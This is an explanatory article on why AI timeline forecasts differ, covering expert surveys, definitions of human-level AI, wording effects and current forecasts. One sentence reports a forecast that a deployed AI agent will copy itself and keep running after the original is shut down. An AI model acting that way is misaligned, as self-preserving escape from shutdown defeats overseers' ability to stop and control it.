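# Why experts disagree about AI timelines, and how to read AI milestone forecasts

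## What an AI timeline forecast is and who makes one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often one comparable to a human's. Researchers, company executives and specialist forecasters publish timelines, and governments and investors plan around them. The forecast dates vary widely. In November 2026, the modellers Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers when machines could take over every human occupation, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

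### Probabilities over years

Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so a useful timeline spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster, Mara, thinks there is a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. A smooth curve through those three points is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that human-level AI has arrived by each year. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because Mara may think there is some chance that human-level AI never arrives.

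Mara's 50% year, 2045, is her median, so half of her probability lies before it and half after it (or on "never"). The single year she thinks most likely is earlier, because she puts 40 percentage points on the 15 years from 2030 to 2045, or about 2.7 points a year, and another 40 on the 45 years after that, or about 0.9 a year. People confuse the median with the most likely year. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, followed the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median was later.

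Suppose 2045 passes without human-level AI. Mara was not wrong, since she gave that outcome a 50% chance. But she now has to drop the half of her probability that lay before 2045 and rescale the rest, which makes her old 75% year her new median. If her curve is a straight line between 2045 and 2090, that year is about 2073. Her median has moved 28 years later solely because human-level AI did not arrive by 2045.

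In a survey, someone also has to combine the answers. The best-known result of the survey by Grace and colleagues is a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right) to each respondent's three pairs, then averaged the curves year by year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The averaged curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. It does not reach 90% until 2186, according to the table in *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024.

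The statement means that, averaged over the respondents and assuming that science continues without major disruption, there is a 50% probability that HLMI will be feasible by 2047. It does not mean that AI researchers expect HLMI in 2047. Possibly none of them holds the averaged view, since one person's 90% and another's 10% also average to 50%. A larger sample does not make the future more certain either. The confidence band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the one for 2022, but Grace and colleagues explain that this is because the survey had more respondents, not because their predictions had converged.

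Other surveys arrive at their medians differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked each expert for a 50% year and took the middle answer, 2040. The mean was 2081, because experts could not choose a year in the past but could choose any year up to 5000. Both figures exclude experts who answered "never". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a conditional median. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose name for AI of broadly human ability) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median would be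 some years later. This is only a rough guide, because medians of different questions don't strictly multiply, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

### Who makes the forecasts

Pollsters survey researchers who have published machine learning papers more often than any other group. These researchers understand the technology, and a survey of thousands of them reaches well beyond the few companies trying to build AGI. But being skilled at research doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues themselves say. In 2022 the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

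The leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. But they also need to raise money, and people who thought the goal was a century away would be unlikely to run such companies. Their statements can also be vague. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as claiming that superintelligence is "in sight", which is neither a date nor a probability. Their forecasts are still worth taking seriously. When Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026, the company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred.

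Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers select for a strong record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other groups mostly lack such a record, which is evidence of good judgement, but it may not carry over to forecasts of an unprecedented event decades away. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than the AI experts did. Superforecasters have since shortened their timelines, and in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 their median year for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. The website Metaculus, which pools hundreds of forecasts, gives a much earlier date, though its forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

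Modellers who extrapolate trends pick something measurable and project it forward. Their assumptions are easy to see, so a sceptic can change one and check how the date moves, but the forecast depends heavily on which trend they choose. One popular choice is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had built an earlier model on it, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they list its "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon would amount to a fully automated programmer, and people disagree strongly about how steeply the trend should curve upwards. In November, the three forecasters concluded from a METR report that AI was already speeding up AI progress at the company Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Their August models, less than three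 months older, had used better inputs, but even the most aggressive of them had given that less than a 4% chance.

The table lists recent forecasts from these groups. The dates differ partly because the forecasts are for different events.

| Forecasters | When | Event | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend modellers | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best humans | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
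| Company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, without a clear definition | 2 to 5 years away | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotic skills | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
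| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |

### Polls of experts since 1972

In the earliest poll on record, from 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build a machine with the intelligence of an adult human. Fewer than a third expected it within 20 years, almost another third said 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. AI Impacts notes that this doesn't fit the common belief that early AI researchers were wildly optimistic. Pessimism was common by 2006, when 41% of those who voted at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never".

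Most of the polls of the next few years were small and drew on people with a special interest in AGI. Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a broader group in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, including the 100 most-cited AI authors and the members of the Greek AI association, and 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) points out that over 40% of the replies still came from people who had attended AGI conferences.

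The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts and colleagues, draws instead on everyone who has recently published at leading machine learning venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Its 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the one year between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which ChatGPT was released. A further round in December 2024 reached over 1,000 researchers. LEAP, which began in the summer of 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Because the panel is stable, a change in its average forecast can show that people changed their minds, whereas a change between two ESPAI rounds might partly reflect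 who replied.

The median forecast in polls put human-level AI 50 years away in 1972, 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. These results only partly fit the old joke that human-level AI is always about 25 years away, a pattern Müller and Bostrom mention as a known failing of AI predictions.

### Milestones and the game of Go

None of these forecasts of human-level AI has had a proper test, because most of the dates are still in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main problems. A forecast is resolved once its outcome is known and it can be scored.

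This is why forecasters want milestones, which are specific achievements with stated conditions, such as folding laundry or beating a professional team at a video game, whose dates people can forecast and later check. Milestones come sooner than human-level AI. The 2023 ESPAI asked about 39 tasks, and the pooled forecasts gave all but six of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The survey defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year if it chose to.

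Some researchers use milestones to test forecasters. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four short-range questions in their expert survey on the automation of human work. Two were about self-driving cars, with deadlines at the end of 2019 and 2021. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to register predictions for that year, after an earlier round in which the typical forecaster was about right on AI test scores and too low on company revenue. Forecasts can also be further off. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, until about 2054. But Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years.

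Victory at Go has the longest history of any milestone in arguments about AI timelines. Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned the game partly by playing against itself, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Even for a milestone this clear, the date depends on the exact wording of the forecast. A forecast that a program would beat a professional came true in October 2015, but a forecast about the very best players was still open until March 2016.

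AI timeline forecasts raise the question of why informed people disagree by decades about human-level AI. They disagree partly because they define it differently, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A second question is how much a forecast should change when a milestone arrives early or fails to arrive on time. Forecasters with similar records on milestones can still disagree about the longer future. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

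## What "human-level" means in each forecast

Forecasters whose dates are decades apart are often predicting different events. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 was for "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The AI Impacts surveys use the same term for something much harder to achieve, since Grace and colleagues require that "unaided machines can accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical worker would meet the first definition, but it would not meet the second if people were still better at even one task, such as repairing violins.

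"Human-level" is a poor description of HLMI. AI improves at different tasks at different speeds, so by the time it overtakes people at the last task, it will be far better than they are at most of the others.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and at lower cost than people. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

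LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

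The panel itself decides whether AGI exists, so panellists are forecasting the year when most of them will agree that it does. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2040. The definition of AGI is also somewhat unclear. A footnote to the institute's article describes it as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher human standard than the 90th percentile and sets no limit on cost.

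The forecasters at the AI Futures Project mostly predict narrower events. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues defined the project's "automated coder" as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather do without its human engineers than without AI. The company could still keep its engineers, because having both is better than having only one. An automated coder need not be able to practise law, or even decide which experiments to run.

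The definition of the superhuman AI researcher uses a similar comparison, in which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers who had no AI. The project's closest equivalent to AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

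### Feasibility, physical work and cost

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine in 2035 that can do everything a pharmacist does. A company starts selling it in 2038, and most pharmacies have one by 2055. A forecaster could give any of these years as the date when AI replaces pharmacists. HLMI and FAOL are about the first year, since both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, whether or not anyone buys it. The automated coder only has to exist inside one company. None of these forecasts is about when most people will lose their jobs to AI, which depends on laws, prices and customers as well as what machines can do.

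A definition that leaves out physical work can also change the forecast date a lot. An AI might outperform every lawyer, programmer and economist while robots still struggle to unblock a drain. That AI could count as TED-AI, and as LEAP's AGI if it was cheap enough and on sale, but it would not count as HLMI or FAOL. So somebody can expect TED-AI by 2030 and HLMI in 2050 without contradiction.

The definitions also differ on cost, which is easier to overlook. If a human professional costs $50 an hour, an AI that does the same work better for $200 an hour meets LEAP's condition, which allows anything under five times the human cost. It doesn't qualify as HLMI, which would have to cost less than $50 an hour. Müller and Bostrom's definition has no cost condition, so a machine could satisfy it at any price. These differences matter most just after an AI first becomes capable of something, when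 running it may be expensive.

Some forecasts are also conditional on how the world behaves. The HLMI dates are conditional on no major disruption to science, and the AI Futures forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project made this clear only in August 2026. Its earlier written materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. As a result, members of a small team with a shared model had been forecasting slightly different things without noticing.

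### Why every task by 2047 but every occupation by 2116?

In most of these comparisons, the more demanding definition gets the later date. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is an exception. It put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, although HLMI seems to guarantee FAOL.

1. Suppose that HLMI has arrived. Machines can then do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Take any occupation, such as surgery. It consists of tasks, including examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, and dealing with complications. Fitting these together into a working day is a task too.
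3. Machines can therefore do everything that a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, so surgery is fully automatable.
4. The same reasoning works for every other occupation, so FAOL has arrived as well.

If this is right, then by any given year FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI, and its 50% date should be 2047 or earlier. It could well be earlier, because people do some tasks that belong to no occupation. The wording also makes FAOL slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that "for any occupation, machines could be built", whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the tasks.

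The second step is the most open to challenge. Grace and colleagues, in the January 2024 preprint of their paper, call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. HLMI covers every task, which presumably includes anything surgeons do at work that a list of their tasks would leave out. Someone might still think there is more to being a surgeon than the tasks, even if machines beat surgeons at all of them. That objection might justify a gap of a few years, but it's hard to see how it could justify a gap of 69 years.

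The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey, so it is not a fluke of one survey. It also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so it does not come from fitting curves and averaging them. Among respondents who had to name a year, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. Among those who had to give probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The survey often put different versions of a question to random subsets of its respondents, so differences between the groups of people are unlikely to explain the gap.

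But the size of the gap in years is somewhat misleading. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the FAOL curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. On a curve that flat, raising everyone's probability by five points would bring the 50% date forward by about ten years. This may be part of why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys, from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023.

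Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they and their preprint suggest several possibilities.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Respondents who expected a war or some other catastrophe to stop AI research would have had to ignore it when forecasting HLMI, but could allow for it when forecasting FAOL. The average probability of arrival within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If HLMI guarantees FAOL, then the chance of FAOL is at least 18.3% multiplied by the chance of no disruption. For the preamble to explain the whole gap, AI researchers would therefore have to think there was at least about a 67% chance of a major disruption to science within ten years. That is implausibly high, so the preamble probably explains only a small part of the gap.

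The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before being asked about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just said that machines will not replace mathematicians until 2120 cannot consistently say that they will replace everyone by 2050. The HLMI question did not follow such a list, so respondents may have pictured a typical hard task, not the hardest.

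The spread of the answers fits this explanation. Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts never split so sharply. We would expect this if some respondents had thought of a job that machines might never do and others had not, but it is indirect evidence. A direct test would ask some respondents the FAOL question without the list of jobs.

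Even if the list of jobs explains the gap between the two dates, it isn't obvious which date to trust. Thinking of the hardest cases might improve people's forecasts, in which case the HLMI date is too early. Or asking for the last job to be automated might encourage people to dwell on exotic exceptions. Answers to another survey question support the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, though the projection is for single areas and doesn't account for acceleration.

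The preprint also suggests that respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Three of the four jobs on the list are at least partly physical, which might have encouraged this. But other answers are evidence against this explanation. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical jobs, which includes their own. Another 77 answers were in the sciences, 56 in healthcare, 49 in management, and 39 in the arts, media and sport. Robots' clumsiness is not the main obstacle to automating most of these jobs. And respondents to another question gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to wire a new house within 17 years, which is sooner than the forecast for HLMI.

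Finally, some respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption, despite instructions not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works, and that might take a very long time even if the machines existed. The preprint bases this suggestion on experience from testing the questions, and nobody knows how many respondents made this mistake.

If HLMI and FAOL are really the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording alone. In that case, many AI researchers do not have a settled view of when machines will be able to do everything that people do. They lean towards the middle of this century when asked about tasks and towards the next century when asked about occupations.

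### The date that people quote

Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, but others usually repeat only one. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them, including two on the economics of AI, gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Seven articles is a small sample, but the result is lopsided. Someone who read only those six would not learn that the survey's date for FAOL was 69 years later.

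Adamczewski thinks it is largely futile to publish two dates and hope that people will quote both, since many will choose the one that suits them. He prefers to merge the answers to the two questions with equal weight. With his other changes to the method, such as using the median forecast instead of the mean, this gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

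That would make it harder to pick a convenient date. But 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory sets of answers, and nobody was asked a question whose answer is 2073. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might prefer to say that expert opinion here is undefined or unstable. Most readers would probably learn more from seeing both dates and being told that they should have been about the same.

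### Headline forecasts in late 2026

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts for the following 12 months. The ninth reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight each describe an event, such as a deployed AI agent copying itself elsewhere and continuing to run after the original is shut down.

This lapse is odd because the report, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, has graded its own predictions since 2018. The grades show why definitions are useful. A year earlier, it had predicted that AI shopping agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. People did shop through agents, but there was no evidence that either figure was reached, so the prediction was a miss. By contrast, a 2018 prediction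 that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" got a partial mark, with the comment that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate it.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), argues that at the end of 2027 some people will say AGI is already here, others will say it is a long way off, and nobody will be able to prove either group wrong. Lee also gives the counterargument that leaving the definition open may be more honest, because people disagree about what AGI is and the choice of definition largely determines the date. But a forecaster can choose a definition without claiming that it is the only correct one. LEAP did this, so people will be able to check its forecast.

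Companies also use their own names for what they expect. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make this prediction more precise before judging it, and then gave it a probability of about 6%. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the 6% applies to the more precise version.

The table gives the main current forecasts, with what each one is about.

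| Forecaster | What has to happen | 50% date | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | "Likely" in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around the end of 2027 (35–65% chance before 2028) | November 2026 |
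| Lifland and colleagues | Automated coder: the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | August 2026 |
| State of AI Report | "AGI", undefined | 2027, with no probability | October 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all non-physical occupations, at up to five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
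| LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI: machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | October 2023 |
| Grace and colleagues | FAOL: machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | October 2023 |

Two of the 2047 dates in the table are for different milestones. The superforecasters' definition excludes physical work and allows AI to be more expensive than people, and their date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The AI researchers' date is for HLMI, which includes physical work and requires AI to be cheaper than people, and they gave it three years ago. The forecasts for the automated coder are also out of date, probably by more than their age suggests. In November the same forecasters came to expect the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

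### Does present AI meet any of these definitions?

AI can now prove major theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but it cannot do all the physical work that people do. It is not yet HLMI, because even one task that people still do better, such as wiring a house, rules that out. FAOL has not been reached either, because no one could yet build machines to do all the work of electricians and surgeons better and more cheaply.

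Müller and Bostrom's definition is easier to meet, because it requires AI to perform only as well as a typical human, and only in most professions. Present AI probably fails it too, because so many professions, from nursing to plumbing, involve physical skill. The result depends partly on whether "most professions" means most job titles or the jobs of most workers, which their wording does not settle.

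LEAP's AGI excludes physical work, but it still requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, and proving theorems is a large part of only one of them. AI also hasn't taken over most of the work at the companies that know best how to use it. According to figures from Anthropic that Lee cites, its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's model research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That is far below 90%, though the share of work a company lets its AI lead is not quite the same as the share the AI could do.

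The automated coder is the narrowest of these milestones and perhaps the closest. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI was making software engineers at the AI companies twice as productive, and that an automated coder would correspond to making them 20 times as productive. He estimated that the productivity gain was growing quickly but that the milestone was still some way off.

Present AI doesn't meet any of the careful definitions of "human-level", however impressive its mathematics. People can claim that "AGI" has already arrived only if they leave the term undefined. The careful definitions are demanding because they require breadth, so a machine can be far ahead of people in one field and still fail to meet nearly all of them.

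But differences in definition cannot explain all of the disagreement. TED-AI and LEAP's AGI are fairly similar. Both exclude physical work, and LEAP's human standard is lower, since it requires performance above the 90th percentile rather than parity with top experts. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. Factoring in the 80% chance that it does, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20%.

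LEAP's extra conditions explain some of the gap between these forecasts. Its AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and the panel has to agree that it exists. LEAP's experts could also allow for governments slowing AI down, which the AI Futures forecasters set aside. But if TED-AI existed in 2027 and nobody held it back, 12 more years would be a surprisingly long time to get a cheap enough version onto the market and persuade half of a panel of experts. Most of the gap seems to come from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

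## How much of the disagreement comes from how experts are asked

Suppose a pollster asks a hundred experts for the chance of HLMI by 2050, and the answers average 50%. All hundred may have said about 50% because each is uncertain. Or half may have said 10% and half 90% because they disagree. Or most may have no settled opinion, and would say 90% to one version of the question and 10% to another.

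Uncertain experts may become more confident as evidence comes in, and experts who disagree might change their minds if they heard one another's arguments. But answers that depend on the wording of the question are poor evidence about AI, however many experts give them. An average can't distinguish these three cases, but ESPAI asked random groups of respondents differently worded questions and released the individual answers, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much of the spread comes from the wording.

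### Naming a year or naming a probability

A fixed-probabilities question supplies a probability and asks for a number of years, as in "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" A fixed-years question supplies the years and asks for the probability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the other half periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. (The 40 should have been 50. It was a mistake in the 2016 survey, which the researchers kept so that they could compare the results.)

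Both versions ask about the same cumulative distribution. Someone whose curve reaches 50% in 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first and "50%" to the second. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, calls the two wordings logically equivalent but reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent.

The table compares the median answers about HLMI in the two surveys. The 2016 figures come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and the 2023 figures from Adamczewski. The last column leaves out the lowest 15% and the highest 15% of answers.

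| Question about HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2023 | Middle 70% of answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 | 2 to 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% | 10% to 95% |

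Both surveys asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. The median year given was 40 years away in the 2016 survey and 20 years away in the 2023 survey. In both surveys, respondents who were asked for a probability gave a median of only 30% for that same date.

In 2023, respondents were randomly split into two groups of more than 800 people each. The groups should therefore have had very similar opinions about AI, so the gap between their answers must come almost entirely from the wording. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them, the 50% point was 17 years away for the people who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. The survey's famous date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. If the researchers had used only one wording,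 their headline date would have been about 2040 with the first or about 2057 with the second.

The effect appears in more than one survey and in questions about more than HLMI. Grace and colleagues observed it in all their prediction questions in 2016. *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reports that it also appeared in most of the questions when the team first tested them on online workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who named probabilities.

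For some jobs, a typical answer to one version of the question would be an extreme answer to the other. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 forecasts for retail salespeople, the median person who named probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Among the people who named years, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

It is not clear why the wording matters so much. Perhaps people choose numbers that sound moderate, such as a wait of twenty years or a probability of 30%, and few check what one implies about the other. Psychologists had already documented the difference, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

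The wording matters when people compare polls. Müller and Bostrom asked experts to name years, so it is fairer to compare their median of 2040 with the 2057 median of people who named years in the 2016 survey than with the blended date of 2061. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI can't be due to wording, because both rounds used both wordings. Even the people who named probabilities in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, which is sooner than the blended 37 years of 2022. Such surveys seem better at detecting a change of opinion than at establishing a date.

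Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. The probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. Some of these people had given three probabilities that added up to 100, apparently thinking they were dividing up a total.

The effect of wording can be far larger for very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible than these graduates, and a question about HLMI doesn't involve such tiny numbers.

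### How far apart the experts are

Wording can't explain the very large differences between people who answered the same version of the same question. In 2023, among researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. Among those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% ran from 4% to 75%.

Wording can move a published median by decades, but it explains only a small part of why individual researchers give different answers about HLMI. Changing the wording doubles the typical number of years, whereas among people who saw the same wording, the 85th-percentile answer is seven times the 15th. If the answers are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, a rough calculation attributes about 12% of the total variance to wording. That share would be considerably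 higher if it included the gap between questions about tasks and questions about occupations.

Some of the remaining 88% may be noise rather than real disagreement, meaning that the same person would have given a different number a week later. Nobody in the 2023 survey answered both versions of a question, so the data provide no direct measure of how consistent individuals are.

The nearest thing to a test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers to the same wording. In a little over three years, the group's 50% date for HLMI had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant. It might reflect a change of mind, unstable opinions or chance.

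Their main sample gives another reason to doubt that the answers are precise. Zhang and colleagues asked these new respondents about an easier milestone than HLMI, in which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers about HLMI with the same method. They interpret the similarity as a sign that expert opinion was stable. But an easier milestone should have an earlier date, so perhaps respondents paid little attention to the definition. Or perhaps opinion had shifted towards later dates, as it had among the 49, and the easier definition offset the change.

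Adamczewski thinks any summary of ESPAI should show the spread between people as well as the central date. When he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ran from 25% to 100%. He acknowledges that these ranges somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because they combine people who saw different wordings. But the ranges for single questions are also wide. For retail salespeople, the middle half of the probabilities for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

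#### Which researchers expect HLMI sooner

The largest known difference between groups of researchers is geographical. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was even wider between the two best-represented countries, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Grace and colleagues used place of undergraduate study as a stand-in for country of origin, and many of the people in the Asian group now work elsewhere.

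The paper's regression, a statistical model that separates the influence of several factors, held wording, seniority and citations constant. Its estimates imply that the North American group's timelines were still nearly three times as long as the Asian group's, so the two wordings don't explain this gap. The difference between the wordings in that survey was much smaller, at about 29%.

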